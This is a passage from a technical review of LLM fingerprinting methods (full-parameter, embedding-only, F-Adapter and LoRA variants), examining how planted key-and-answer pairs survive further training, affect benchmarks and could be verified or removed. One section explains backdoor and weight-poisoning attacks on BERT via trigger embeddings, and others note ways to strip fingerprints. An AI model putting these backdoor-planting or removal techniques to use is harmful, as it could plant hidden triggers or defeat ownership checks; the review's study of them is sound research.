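| LLaMA2 13B | Alpaca-GPT4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LLaMA2 13B | ShareGPT | 100% | 100% | 0.9% |
| LLaMA2 13B | Dolly | 100% | 100% | 35.7% |
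| Mistral 7B | Alpaca-GPT4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | ShareGPT | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | Dolly | 100% | 96.3% | 0% |
| Amber 7B | Alpaca-GPT4 | 75% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Amber 7B | ShareGPT | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Amber 7B | Dolly | 100% | 100% | 0% |

At temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable token, eleven of the twelve user models kept every key. The exception was Amber after training on Alpaca-GPT4. This result is much better than the first recipe's and close to the 100% that the F-Adapter variant reached.

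The result also holds for users who train the model with methods that need less compute. When Xu and colleagues repeated the further training with LoRA or LLaMA-Adapter, which leave the original weights fixed and train small additions, every key survived in all twelve models. This makes sense because the weights that hold the fingerprint don't change.

#### Eight keys, and a different training set

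The scores suggest that Xu and colleagues used eight keys here, rather than the ten they give for most of their experiments. A score of 75% is impossible with ten keys but fits six correct answers out of eight. The scores at temperature 0.7 are averages over ten runs, so eight keys would make 80 trials, and 97.5%, 96.3%, 91.3% and 87.5% match 78, 77, 73 and 70 successes. Ten keys would make 100 trials, and every score would be a whole percentage.

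*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the settings in the official repository use 128 training examples. Eight are fingerprint pairs, 112 are ordinary instructions and answers, and eight are prompts that resemble a key but must not produce the planted answer.

This differs from the paper's recipe in two other ways. It uses 14 ordinary examples for each fingerprint pair, whereas the paper reports using five throughout. *EverTracer* independently mentions the same factor of 14. It also includes counterexamples, which the paper does not describe. The repaired results probably come from a training set about twice the size of the published one, with a larger share of normal text. This difference in data, rather than the new loss or template, may explain some of the improvement over the first recipe.

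The repository also has a much more lenient decision rule. According to Sun and colleagues, one exact match out of eight is enough for a detection. All twelve models in the table, including Amber, pass under that rule.

#### What happens when the service adds randomness

An online service may not let customers set the temperature, so the publisher has to cope with whatever value it uses. At temperature $T$, the system divides the model's scores $z$ by $T$ before converting them into probabilities:

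$$p_T = \mathrm{softmax}(z / T).$$

The lower the temperature, the larger the most probable token's lead over the others. Xu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and two filters. One keeps only the 50 most probable tokens, and the other, called top-p, keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%.

These settings make it fairly easy for the model to produce a planted answer. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 90% and a single rival 10%. At temperature 0.7 the right token's probability rises to about 96%, and the top-p filter then removes the rival. A service that sampled at temperature 1 without filters would be a harder test.

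Amber's success rate rose from 75% at temperature 0 to 87.5% with sampling. If the six keys that worked at temperature 0 never missed with sampling, the two that failed must have produced the answer in 10 of their 20 trials. For those two keys, the right answer was probably a close second at temperature 0, so the model gave it only when sampling. A publisher can therefore repeat the query. If a key works half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of producing the answer at least once.

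Xu and colleagues also tested whether the average success rate at temperature 0.7 is above 75%, and the p-values are all 0.001 or lower. But the ten runs repeat the same prompts on the same model, so the test covers only the randomness of sampling. The larger uncertainty is how well the fingerprint would work after training on a different user's data. The evidence on that comes from twelve models, trained on three public datasets by users who were not trying to remove the fingerprint.

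### Effects on ordinary performance

Xu and colleagues measured the four models before and after planting the repaired fingerprint on about two dozen standard tests, ranging from grammar to school science. They ran each test with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot), with one and with five. The average scores are:

| Model | Zero-shot, before and after | One-shot, before and after | Five-shot, before and after |
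|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 52.73, 53.40 | 55.60, 57.19 | 56.84, 58.09 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 55.05, 55.07 | 60.07, 60.64 | 60.82, 61.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.62, 57.22 | 61.43, 61.91 | 62.81, 63.69 |
| Amber 7B | 48.69, 49.22 | 49.81, 50.47 | 51.07, 51.38 |

All twelve averages went up, by between 0.02 and 1.59 points. Learning to answer gibberish with "hedgehog" is unlikely to make a model better at science questions. Xu and colleagues suggest that the gains come from the regularization samples, because they teach the model to follow instructions.

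This is plausible because the four models are base models with little or no training of that kind, so even a hundred good examples could help. Training the same models on the regularization samples alone would test this. Without that comparison, the table shows only the combined effect of the fingerprint pairs and the regularization samples. The pairs could still do a little damage that the regularization samples outweigh. A publisher whose model already follows instructions well might then get the damage without the benefit.

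The averages also obscure losses on individual tests. Amber's zero-shot score on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, fell from 89.3 to 84.5. On MultiRC, a reading test, the five-shot score fell in all four models, most of all in LLaMA2 7B, from 49.7 to 43.3. MultiRC is a strange measure here, because the untouched models also tend to score lower when the prompt contains more worked examples. Other changes mean very little. LLaMA2 7B's gain of 3.6 points on a test called CB corresponds to just two more correct answers out of 56, from 25 to 27.

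A publisher should therefore check the abilities that matter for their own model rather than rely on the average. Still, the repaired version causes nothing like the collapse that Xu and colleagues saw on SuperGLUE with the first recipe.

### Near misses and leaks

One drawback of the repaired fingerprint is the loose trigger described earlier, which was worst in the two LLaMA2 models trained further on Dolly. The nonzero near-miss rates in the table above are consistent with 1, 22 and 40 hits out of 112 prompts. If each model was tested on 112 prompts, a few chance hits can't explain the higher Dolly rates.

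The trigger may have been loose before the further training, with the other datasets tightening it rather than Dolly loosening it. Xu and colleagues do not give near-miss rates for these models from before that training, so their results do not rule this out. Cai and colleagues' results make it more likely, since three of the four chat models they tested straight after planting already had loose triggers.

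The eight counterexamples in the repository make these results more worrying. If both teams used those settings, eight were too few to teach the models to tell real keys from imitations. A publisher could easily generate and add many more, but none of these studies measured how many it would take or whether the fingerprint would then last as long.

One benefit of a loose trigger is that a damaged key may still produce the planted answer. *EverTracer* tested its LoRA version by randomly deleting 10% of the characters in each prompt, and the planted answer still appeared 75% of the time on LLaMA2 and 92.5% on LLaMA3. A service that slightly garbles its customers' prompts would therefore not necessarily hide the fingerprint.

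Leaks in ordinary text seem to be a smaller problem. In the free-writing test mentioned earlier, Xu and colleagues found the planted answer in one of LLaMA2 7B's 2,000 passages, a rate of 0.05%. They didn't find it in the other three models' passages, but after 2,000 trials the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, so a user who generates enough text might find the answer in any of these models.

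Leaking a key would be worse than leaking the answer, which is public, because a user with the key could train the fingerprint away. Xu and colleagues searched the passages for the answer but do not report searching for the keys. Computing the loss only on the answer does not specifically train the model to write the keys, but a publisher could easily search for them before release.

### Where the figure of 40% comes from

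Xu and colleagues label both recipes SFT. The result of about 40% appears in their main comparison with the F-Adapter variant, and the repaired result appears later in a separate table. A reader who stops at the main comparison will conclude that full-parameter fingerprints mostly disappear. On the project page, they warn that the SFT results in that comparison do not come from the SFT variant they recommend.

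The first recipe has still shaped the method's reputation. Cai and colleagues describe full-parameter fingerprinting as effective "but at the cost of degrading the model's overall performance". That is true of the first recipe, but the repaired recipe's average scores show no such degradation. In their own comparison, which used the published code, they do count the method's persistence among the good results.

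*CTCC* (2025), which proposes a different fingerprint, combines the Dialogue Template with LoRA and treats the result as equivalent to the SFT variant. It attributes its weaker results for the method partly to the gap in the original paper between the F-Adapter's near-perfect score and the SFT score. However, that gap occurs with the Simple Template. With the Dialogue Template and full-parameter training, the original average over twelve models is 97.9%, so the switch to LoRA is a more likely reason for the difference. Sun and colleagues also embedded their version with LoRA, and few of its keys survived later training. Because both results come from LoRA, neither tests the repaired full-parameter recipe.

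## Training only the embeddings, with and without a private adapter

Full-parameter training can change any part of the model, and in the first recipe it changed too much. Xu and colleagues therefore tried limiting the change to the embedding table, where the model looks up a vector for each token before it computes anything else. In the embedding-only variant, the publisher trains this table and releases it. In the F-Adapter variant, the publisher also trains a small extra map with the table and keeps the map private. The embedding-only variant did poorly and the F-Adapter variant succeeded in every test, but the two were tested in very different ways.

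### Backdoors in word vectors

The idea of hiding a backdoor in word vectors comes from attacks on text classifiers. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) describes an attacker who publishes a doctored copy of BERT, a model that many people fine-tune for classification. To help the backdoor survive the victim's fine-tuning, the attacker uses rare letter combinations such as "cf" as triggers. Fine-tuning updates a word's vector only when the word occurs in the training data, so if the victim's data rarely contains "cf", its vector barely changes.

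They call their technique embedding surgery. To make a model classify negative film reviews containing "cf" as positive, the attacker finds ten words that strongly indicate praise and replaces the vector for "cf" with the average of their vectors. The attacker then trains the whole model, with a penalty on changes that would conflict with the victim's later fine-tuning. After that fine-tuning, adding "cf" made the model classify every negative review in a standard test set as positive. But training with the penalty and without the surgery had the same effect on at least 99.8% of them, so this test can't show how much the surgery added.

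In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) changed only the trigger's row in BERT's embedding table, which is 768 numbers. Text without the trigger never uses that row, so the model's output for it doesn't change. On the same film reviews, accuracy was 92.55% before and after the attack, and the trigger worked every time. Both results held even when the attacker had only general Wikipedia text, whereas training the whole model on that text reduced its accuracy to 62.39%. In a separate test, the trigger still worked at least 98% of the time after users fine-tuned the attacked model on their own reviews.

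The fingerprint in *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring* adapts this attack. The publisher fine-tunes a copy of the model on a task that users are likely to choose, trains only the trigger words' vectors in that copy, and then moves them into the original model for release. The reasoning is that later fine-tuning affects word vectors less than it affects the higher layers.

A fingerprint for a text-generating model is harder to hide in this way. One strong vector can change a classifier's choice among a few labels, but a language model has to produce ハリネズミ token by token, choosing from 32,000 candidates at each step. The trigger "cf" also rarely occurs in ordinary text, whereas the keys that Xu and colleagues use contain many tokens that do. Changing the embedding rows for those tokens changes the model's behaviour on ordinary text too, so Yang and colleagues' exact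 guarantee no longer holds.

### The embedding-only variant

In the embedding-only variant, the publisher uses the same kind of fingerprint pairs and regularization samples as before but trains only the embedding table, which has about 131 million parameters in LLaMA2 7B.

This variant learned the pairs worst of the three, and it hurt SuperGLUE performance more than the first full-parameter recipe did. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor learning to limited capacity. They think the damage comes from large changes to the embedding table, since it was the only part that training could change.

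The 131 million trainable parameters are plenty for ten pairs. The problem is that an embedding table gives a token the same vector wherever it occurs. Suppose a key contains the token 山 ("mountain"). Training can change its vector so that the model is more likely to answer "hedgehog", but the model then also uses the new vector in every other sentence that contains 山.

The layers above the embedding table combine information from different positions, so they could learn a more selective rule, such as responding to 山 only amid gibberish and before the word FINGERPRINT. This variant keeps those layers fixed, so training has to find input vectors that push them towards the right answer.

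It also can't adjust the final matrix $W$, which scores the candidates for the next token. LLaMA keeps this matrix separate from the embedding table, so training can make ハ a more likely output only indirectly, by changing the input embeddings.

This may also explain why English benchmark scores drop when most of the key is Chinese, Japanese or random fragments. LLaMA's tokenizer normally puts a special marker at the start of every text, and the marker has its own row in the embedding table. If fingerprint training changes that row, it changes the input for every prompt in every language. The regularization samples discourage such changes, but there are only 50. Computing the loss on the whole text makes the problem worse, because the embeddings are then also trained to make the fixed layers predict the key's random characters.

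After later training, the embedding-only fingerprint had a success rate of 40–48% on the ten decoder models and 76% on mT5. The decoder average was 43.2%, compared with 40.6% for the first full-parameter recipe. The embedding-only variant had learned fewer pairs initially, so it lost less during later training. This fits the idea that fine-tuning disturbs word vectors less than other weights, although a difference of 2.6 points is weak evidence.

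The secret string helps here. With the word FINGERPRINT alone as the key, the decoder models averaged 33%, and every one did better with the full key. The average gain was about 10 points, compared with 3.4 points under full-parameter training. This may be because a longer key has more vectors to train.

The embedding-only variant has an advantage over the F-Adapter because the publisher can test a suspect model through its answers alone. But the repaired full-parameter variant has this advantage too, and it did better than embedding-only training in the comparison that led to the repair. A publisher therefore has little reason to train only the embeddings.

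### How the F-Adapter changes a vector

The F-Adapter is a linear map between the embedding table and the rest of the model. Let $E$ be the table and $E[C]$ the rows for a prompt $C$, one row of $d$ numbers per token. The adapter replaces them with

$$E[C] + E[C]AB = E[C](I + AB),$$

where $A$ is a $d \times d'$ matrix, $B$ is a $d' \times d$ matrix and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The number $d'$, called the rank, is much smaller than $d$.

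Here is a toy example with vectors of three numbers and a rank of 1:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.2 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying a token's vector $e$ by $A$ gives one number, and multiplying that number by $B$ gives the shift that the adapter adds to $e$.

| Token | Vector $e$ | $eA$ | Shift $eAB$ | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
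| P | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0.2, −0.4) | (2, 1.2, −0.4) |
| Q | (−2, 0, 3) | 2 | (0, 0.4, −0.8) | (−2, 0.4, 2.2) |
| R | (0, 3, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |

All the shifts lie along the same line, and $A$ determines how far each token moves along it. A higher rank allows shifts in more directions. The adapter processes each token separately, so the fixed layers still have to recognise a key as a sequence.

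The two matrices contain $2dd'$ numbers. With $d = 4{,}096$ and an illustrative rank of $d' = 16$, that is 131,072 numbers, exactly a thousandth of the number in LLaMA2 7B's embedding table. A full $d \times d$ matrix would contain almost 17 million.

#### Does it add capacity?

Xu and colleagues say that they added the adapter to increase the model's capacity, since the embedding table alone had trouble learning the pairs. Strictly speaking, the adapter adds none, at least in models like LLaMA that use the table only for input. Multiplying the table by $I + AB$ just gives another table of the same size:

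$$E' = E(I + AB).$$

Embedding-only training can set the embedding table to any values, including those produced with the F-Adapter. It could therefore produce any fingerprint that a model can learn with the F-Adapter, but in practice training didn't find it.

More likely, the model learns better because the adapter makes a good solution easier to find. A row of the table gets a correction only from the places where its token occurs, but every token in every example contributes to the corrections for $A$ and $B$. A small change in either matrix also shifts the embeddings of the whole vocabulary at once. Training can therefore make a large, coordinated change through the adapter while the rows hardly move.

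This also affects the comparison of harmlessness, because a publisher who trains only the embeddings has to release everything that training changed, while one who uses the F-Adapter can withhold the part that probably changed most. The model with its adapter might do as badly on ordinary tasks as the embedding-only model, but this wouldn't affect users, who never run it with the adapter.

### Training, release and verification

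The publisher trains the table and the adapter jointly. With $\theta_n$ for all the other weights, $S$ for the training set and $L$ for the loss, training looks for

$$(E_P, A, B) = \arg\min_{E, A, B} \; \sum_{(x,y) \in S} L\big(M(E(I + AB) \cup \theta_n)(x),\, y\big),$$

while $\theta_n$ stays fixed. The publisher then releases $M(E_P \cup \theta_n)$, which is the new table and the original layers without the adapter. The adapter and the keys stay private.

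This training needs little memory. The embedding table in LLaMA2 13B has about 164 million numbers, and training them with Adam takes under 3 gigabytes. The fixed weights add about 26 gigabytes if the publisher stores them in 16-bit form. The total fits easily on one A100, so this is probably the variant that took under a minute.

After a stranger's training, the suspect model has a table $E_U$ and other weights that may differ a great deal from the publisher's. The publisher then builds a hybrid model for the test:

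1. Take the embedding table $E_U$ from the suspect.
2. Apply the private adapter, which gives $E_U(I + AB)$.
3. Attach the publisher's original layers $\theta_n$, leaving out the suspect's.
4. Enter each key $x_i$ and check whether the hybrid answers ハリネズミ.

A fingerprint counts as present if

$$M(E_U(I + AB) \cup \theta_n)(x_i) = y \quad \text{for every key } x_i.$$

For this test, the publisher needs only the suspect's embedding table. For LLaMA2 7B the table is about 260 megabytes in 16-bit form, so a company could in principle settle a dispute by handing over 2% of its model. But the publisher couldn't tell from this test whether the company had handed over the right table.

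### A perfect record on 51 models

Xu and colleagues trained ten fingerprinted models separately on each of five datasets and an eleventh, Vicuna, on one, which gave 51 user models. This training used between about 45,000 and 219,000 examples per model, and every key still worked in all 51.

They also planted three fingerprints in LLaMA2 7B one after another, training the model on a different instruction dataset after each. In the final model, all three still had a 100% success rate. They compare this to a permissive software licence, under which later developers can add their own terms but must keep the original notice.

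Xu and colleagues' test of how easily someone could guess a key also shows what the adapter contributes. The "other key sets" are the alternative keys described earlier, which they had not planted in these models.

| Models tested | Planted keys | Other key sets | Ordinary prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 originals, no adapter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 releases, no adapter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
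| 11 releases, with adapter | 100% | 0% | 0% | 9.2% |
| 51 user models, no adapter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 51 user models, with adapter | 100% | 0% | 0% | 9.2% |

Without the adapter, even the correct keys don't produce the set answer, "hedgehog". This helps keep the fingerprint secret, because a user who tries millions of prompts won't come across the answer, whereas the full-parameter variant sometimes produced it in response to gibberish similar to the keys.

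With the adapter, near misses sometimes work, but the other key sets never do. This is probably because near misses draw on the same 31 strings as the real keys and so share many of their tokens, while the other sets use different phrases or random vocabulary entries. The trigger therefore seems to respond to particular tokens much more than to gibberish in general.

### What the perfect score measures

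For the full-parameter variant, persistence means that the suspect model still gives the planted answer. The F-Adapter score can't measure this. The released model never gives the answer, so later training has no planted behaviour to preserve or erase.

Only the hybrid's embedding table comes from the suspect. In LLaMA2 7B, about 98% of the hybrid's weights are the publisher's layers, and the adapter is the publisher's too. The test never runs the suspect's other layers, which later training may have changed completely. If someone replaced those layers with random numbers, the suspect would produce nonsense but still pass. A suspect that kept the publisher's layers would probably fail if its embedding table had been retrained from scratch with a new tokenizer, even though about 98% of the original weights remained.

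Some of the successes follow directly from this arrangement. LoRA and LLaMA-Adapter, as usually applied, work on the attention layers and don't change the embedding table. The suspect's table is then identical to the released one, and the publisher is repeating the test that the model passed before release. A footnote in the conference version of *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* says that verification in this case "can always succeed". Xu and colleagues count this as robustness, but the later training could not have removed the fingerprint.

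The 51 user models are a better test, because later training did change the rows for nearly all the tokens in the keys. Xu and colleagues argue that the fingerprint survives because the full sequence is rare, which leaves the model's processing of it mostly intact. This makes sense for a fingerprint in the upper layers, but the embedding table has no row for a sequence, and the hybrid processes the sequence with the publisher's original layers. Survival in the hybrid therefore depends on how far the individual rows moved.

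We can write the suspect's table as $E_U = E_P + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is everything that later training changed. The vectors that enter the publisher's layers are then

$$E_U(I + AB) = E_P(I + AB) + \Delta(I + AB).$$

The first term is what the publisher tested before release, and the second is a disturbance. In the toy example, suppose later training moves token P from (2, 1, 0) to (2.02, 0.99, 0.01). Its adapted vector then moves from (2, 1.2, −0.4) to (2.02, 1.194, −0.398), a change of about the same size. If the disturbance is small enough for all the tokens in a key, the hybrid still gives the planted answer.

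The hybrid's near-miss rate fits this account. It was 9.2% for both the releases and the user models, so later training had no visible effect on the hybrid's mistakes either. In the full-parameter variant, the rate after later training varied widely with the model and the data.

#### Some fingerprints did fail

Not every key passes the test. With the key "green idea nose", the F-Adapter variant had a success rate of only 14–38% on the decoder models, though some of these pairs may have been missing from the start.

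The single-key experiment on LLaMA2 7B is clearer. The fingerprint keyed to the bare word FINGERPRINT survived fine-tuning on two of the five datasets, so the model must have learned the pair. The publisher's layers and adapter were the same in all five tests, so only changes to the embedding table could have caused the three failures.

Later training can therefore move the vectors far enough to break a weak association. This may also be why the MD5 keys, which use only digits and the letters a to f, did slightly worse than the other key sets. Digits and single letters are common in ordinary text, so later training probably adjusts their vectors more often. A publisher who wants an F-Adapter fingerprint to last has reason to choose long keys made of less common tokens.

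### The released tables barely changed

Xu and colleagues ran the ten decoder models on about two dozen standard tests before and after planting the F-Adapter fingerprint. The paper lists 75 scores per model, because it reports 25 results for each of three prompt formats. The average scores barely moved:

| Model | Zero-shot, before and after | One-shot, before and after | Five-shot, before and after |
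|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52.51, 52.50 | 53.95, 53.90 | 55.58, 55.58 |
| LLaMA 13B | 54.95, 54.89 | 58.40, 58.42 | 59.74, 59.98 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 52.73, 52.73 | 55.60, 55.60 | 56.84, 56.84 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 55.05, 55.05 | 60.07, 60.07 | 60.82, 60.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.62, 56.60 | 61.43, 61.40 | 62.81, 62.93 |
| Amber 7B | 48.69, 48.47 | 49.81, 49.57 | 51.07, 51.11 |
| RedPajama 7B | 49.24, 49.24 | 47.73, 47.73 | 51.45, 51.44 |
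| GPT-J 6B | 47.51, 47.52 | 48.20, 48.15 | 49.46, 49.53 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 47.66, 47.64 | 48.38, 48.38 | 48.93, 48.93 |
| Vicuna 7B | 55.04, 55.04 | 56.17, 56.17 | 56.99, 56.99 |

No average moved by more than 0.24 points. As evidence of harmlessness, this is hard to beat.

For LLaMA2 7B, LLaMA2 13B and Vicuna, all 75 individual scores are identical to two decimal places. Even on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, one more right or wrong answer would change the score by about 0.01 points. Fine-tuning that had any real effect on the model would normally change a few answers.

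The regularization samples may have caused the small improvements in the repaired full-parameter variant, but no comparable improvement appears here. Its absence would also make sense if the released tables contained almost nothing of what the models had learned in training.

Xu and colleagues write that the fingerprint is harmless because the released embeddings "undergo minimal alterations". In the three models with identical scores, the alterations may have been too small to have any effect. If the tests ran in 16-bit precision, rounding could have removed them.

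*LLaMA2-7B-fingerprinted-adapter*, which the account cnut1648 uploaded to Hugging Face, contains all 6.74 billion weights in 32-bit precision, so anyone with the original LLaMA2 7B can subtract one embedding table from the other to see which rows changed and by how much.

### The missing control

If the released table is almost the same as the original, the original might pass the test too. Let $E_0$ be the table before fingerprinting and $\delta$ the change that fingerprint training made to it, so that $E_P = E_0 + \delta$. Applying the private adapter to the original table gives

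$$E_0(I + AB) = E_P(I + AB) - \delta(I + AB).$$

This has the same form as the expression for a suspect model, with $-\delta$ in place of $\Delta$. The hybrid gave the right answer with the $\Delta$ from each of the 51 user models, all of which had been trained on at least 45,000 further examples. Fingerprint training used about 60 examples, though it may have gone through them several times. If $\delta$ is smaller than the changes the fingerprint is known to survive, the original, unfingerprinted model would probably pass the fingerprint test too.

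This inference could be wrong because $\delta$ was trained to produce the planted answer, so removing it could do more harm than a larger change in another direction. The result may also differ between models. Amber's scores moved more than LLaMA2's, so its embedding table may contain more of the fingerprint.

Applying the private adapter to the same model's original embedding table and entering the keys would show whether the adapter can produce the set answer without the trained embeddings. Xu and colleagues tested the original models without the adapter, and the released and user models both with and without it, but they don't report testing the originals with it. The original models failed without the adapter, but this proves little because the fingerprinted releases did too.

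They tested the LLaMA2 adapter with GPT-J's embeddings, and the planted answer did not appear, so the adapter and the publisher's layers don't produce it with every embedding table. But GPT-J uses a different tokenizer and was trained separately, so its vectors have no particular relation to the ones LLaMA2's layers were trained on. The answer would almost certainly not have appeared in this test whether or not the released table contained a fingerprint. The first-generation LLaMA would have been a harder test, since it shares LLaMA2's tokenizer. Finding out whether planting the fingerprint made a difference requires testing the adapter with LLaMA2's original embeddings.

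If the original table failed, the small changes in the released table would be a real fingerprint. A publisher could then give different customers differently marked copies and find out which of them had leaked. If it passed, the method would be closer to an intrinsic fingerprint, which relies on a feature that the model already had. The adapter would be a detector for LLaMA2's embedding table, and changing the table before release would be unnecessary. (It would also be easier to train an adapter after the fact to support a false claim.)

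Such a detector could still give useful evidence of descent, because an unrelated model is unlikely to have nearly the same embedding table. But a publisher who has the suspect's table can compare it with the original directly. Zhang and Goldstein's test makes this comparison and measures how unlikely the similarity would be by chance. The F-Adapter test gives only a count of correct answers, and nobody has measured how often a closely related but independent table would pass.

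The F-Adapter test also has a weakness that some direct comparisons avoid. A user can shuffle the columns of the embedding table and rearrange all the other layers to match. The suspect then behaves exactly as before, but its table no longer fits the publisher's layers, so the hybrid receives scrambled vectors. The publisher could try to recover the original column order by comparing the tables directly, but a good match would already be evidence of descent. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues instead look for descent in what they call invariant spectral signatures of a model. Spectral measures such as singular values suit this purpose because shuffling a matrix's columns doesn't change them.

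## Planting the answer with LoRA or by editing selected weights

The F-Adapter test needs the suspect model's embedding table, so it is little use against a company that only sells access to its model. In later fingerprinting papers, "adapter" usually means LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which changes the layers of the model itself, so the publisher can test a suspect just by asking it questions. It is less clear how long the planted answers last. Published success rates after further training range from 0% to 100%, and most come from a single research group.

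### What LoRA changes

LLaMA2 7B has 224 large weight matrices in its layers. LoRA keeps each matrix $W$ fixed and learns a correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $B$ is an $m \times r$ matrix and $A$ is an $r \times n$ matrix. The rank $r$ is small, often 8 or 16. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. $B$ normally starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first.

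A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains almost 17 million numbers, but its rank-8 correction needs only 65,536. Corrections for all 224 matrices come to about 20 million numbers, or 0.3% of the model. The embedding-only variant trains more than six times as many numbers and still learned its pairs poorly, so their location seems to matter more than their count. LoRA can change the layers above the embedding table, and those layers can learn a more selective rule.

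The F-Adapter also multiplies two thin matrices, which may be why people confuse the two. They differ in almost every way that matters to a publisher:

| | F-Adapter | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | token vectors, before the first layer | weight matrices inside the layers |
| What the publisher trains | the adapter and the embedding table | usually only $A$ and $B$ |
| What the publisher releases | the model without the adapter | the model with $BA$ added to its weights |
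| What verification needs | the suspect's embedding table, the private adapter and the publisher's layers | the keys and the suspect's answers |

Adding $BA$ to $W$ is called merging. The result has the same shape as $W$, so a user receives what looks like an ordinary model. If the publisher shipped the LoRA matrices as a separate file, the user could remove the fingerprint by deleting that file.

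Merging the adapter into the weights doesn't protect the fingerprint if a clean copy of the same model is available. Anyone with both copies can subtract one from the other, recover $BA$ and remove it. The same subtraction works against a full-parameter fingerprint, so a publisher should never release the unmarked version of a marked model.

### The fingerprint that vanished from LLaMA

Xu, Wang and colleagues had found LoRA fingerprints gentler than full-parameter ones but easier to erase. In the LoRA versions of the hedgehog fingerprint that *EverTracer* and *CTCC* tested, every model gave all the planted answers at first. After further training, the success rates were:

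| Later training data | LLaMA2 7B | LLaMA3 8B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 52,000 examples | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| ShareGPT, 6,000 examples | 0% | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Dolly, 15,000 examples | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The Falcon results appear only in *EverTracer*. The other nine results are identical in the two papers, and Zhenhua Xu and Meng Han of Zhejiang University worked on both. They probably reported one experiment twice, so the matching results shouldn't count as a replication.

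The later training here also used LoRA. In the 2024 tests, full-parameter fingerprints survived LoRA training in all twelve models, so such training doesn't always erase a fingerprint. The zeros also show that a fingerprint can disappear even though the weights that hold it stay fixed, because the weights the user adds change what the model computes and can cancel the planted response.

Both papers suggest that LoRA may be "marginally less effective" than full-parameter training at preserving the planted answers. That wording understates the difference, since retention fell to zero with LoRA, while the repaired full-parameter recipe kept every key in LLaMA2 7B at temperature 0.

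#### A better comparison

*CTCC* also compares the two kinds of training using its own fingerprint, whose trigger is a contradiction between two turns of a conversation. For example, a user says they don't like drinking water and later mentions drinking three bottles that day. The training set has 500 contradictory conversations, 500 that begin the same way but stay consistent, and 1,000 ordinary ones.

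The authors planted this fingerprint in LLaMA2 7B with LoRA and again with full-parameter training:

| | LoRA | Full-parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Success after Alpaca | 41.1% | 100% |
| Success after ShareGPT | 90.5% | 100% |
| Success after Dolly | 96.8% | 100% |
| Average on 19 ordinary tests (53.6 before planting) | 54.1 | 50.5 |

This is the clearest evidence for the trade-off the 2024 paper described. With the same model and fingerprint, LoRA did not lower the model's average score, while full-parameter training lowered it by about three points but made the fingerprint last longer. The drop varied between tests, and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, full-parameter training reduced the score from 74.6 to 63.9.

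The table also shows that LoRA alone can't explain the zeros. On the same LLaMA2 model, with the same ShareGPT and Dolly training, all the hedgehog keys failed, but more than 90% of *CTCC*'s triggers still worked.

One possible reason is that the fingerprints received different amounts of training. *CTCC* reports using identical settings for all the methods it compares, to make the comparison fair. For its own fingerprint, these were rank 8, a learning rate of 0.0001, 12 passes through the data and batches of 16 examples. With these settings, its 2,000 conversations would give 1,500 weight updates, while the 128 examples that Sun and colleagues found in the official repository for the 2024 method would give only 96. If *CTCC* used those 128 examples for the 2024 method, its own fingerprint received more than 15 times as many updates.

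The training examples may matter as well as the extra updates. Five hundred varied examples of one rule could produce a sturdier association than eight strings of gibberish. Training the hedgehog keys for 1,500 updates could separate these explanations, but neither paper reports this.

The main method in *EverTracer* also suggests that what a LoRA update teaches a model can last. It uses LoRA to make the model memorise 100 ordinary news articles, with no keys or set answers. The tester later checks whether the suspect finds the original articles unusually probable compared with slightly altered versions. On LLaMA2, the test still recognised between 76% and 98% of the articles after the same later training. (These figures aren't directly comparable with the share of keys that work. The threshold allows 5% false positives, and the tester needs the suspect's token probabilities as well as its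 text.)

#### Chain & Hash with LoRA

Results also conflict for Chain & Hash, which uses natural questions as keys and a cryptographic hash to assign each one an answer. Russinovich and colleagues needed at most two trials to verify the LoRA adapters they fingerprinted. *EverTracer* and *CTCC* planted a Chain & Hash fingerprint with LoRA, but after further training its success rate was 0% on every model and dataset.

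The two results use different measures. If half of a large set of keys still work, a tester has a 75% chance of finding a working one within two attempts, so needing only a few trials is compatible with losing many keys, but not all of them. But the reimplementation used only ten question and answer pairs, and in two of the four models one of the ten failed before any later training. It may simply have planted a weak fingerprint.

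### Planting once and copying to other models

A company often builds several products from one base model, such as a chat model and a mathematics model. If it decides to use fingerprints only after building them, it has to plant one in each. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Effectiveness of LoRA-FP for Seamless Transfer Implantation of Fingerprints*, propose planting the fingerprint in the base model with LoRA and then adding the same $BA$ matrices to each derived model. (Zhenhua Xu leads this group. Jiashu Xu led the 2024 work on the original method.)

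Hedgehog fingerprints were moved from four base models to eight derivatives, including Vicuna, WizardMath and the instruction-following versions of Mistral, LLaMA3.1 and Qwen2.5. All eight gave every planted answer without further fingerprint training. The publisher can also stack adapters. A model that received both a hedgehog fingerprint and one made of under-trained tokens still gave all the hedgehog answers.

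According to Xu, Yan and colleagues, LoRA planting takes minutes and less than 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with about an hour and 64 gigabytes for full-parameter training. They also write that LoRA-FP does less damage than full-parameter planting. But the scores they cite compare a moved LoRA adapter with one trained directly on the derivative. The comparison includes neither a full-parameter model nor the original model without a fingerprint.

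#### Fingerprint Vector

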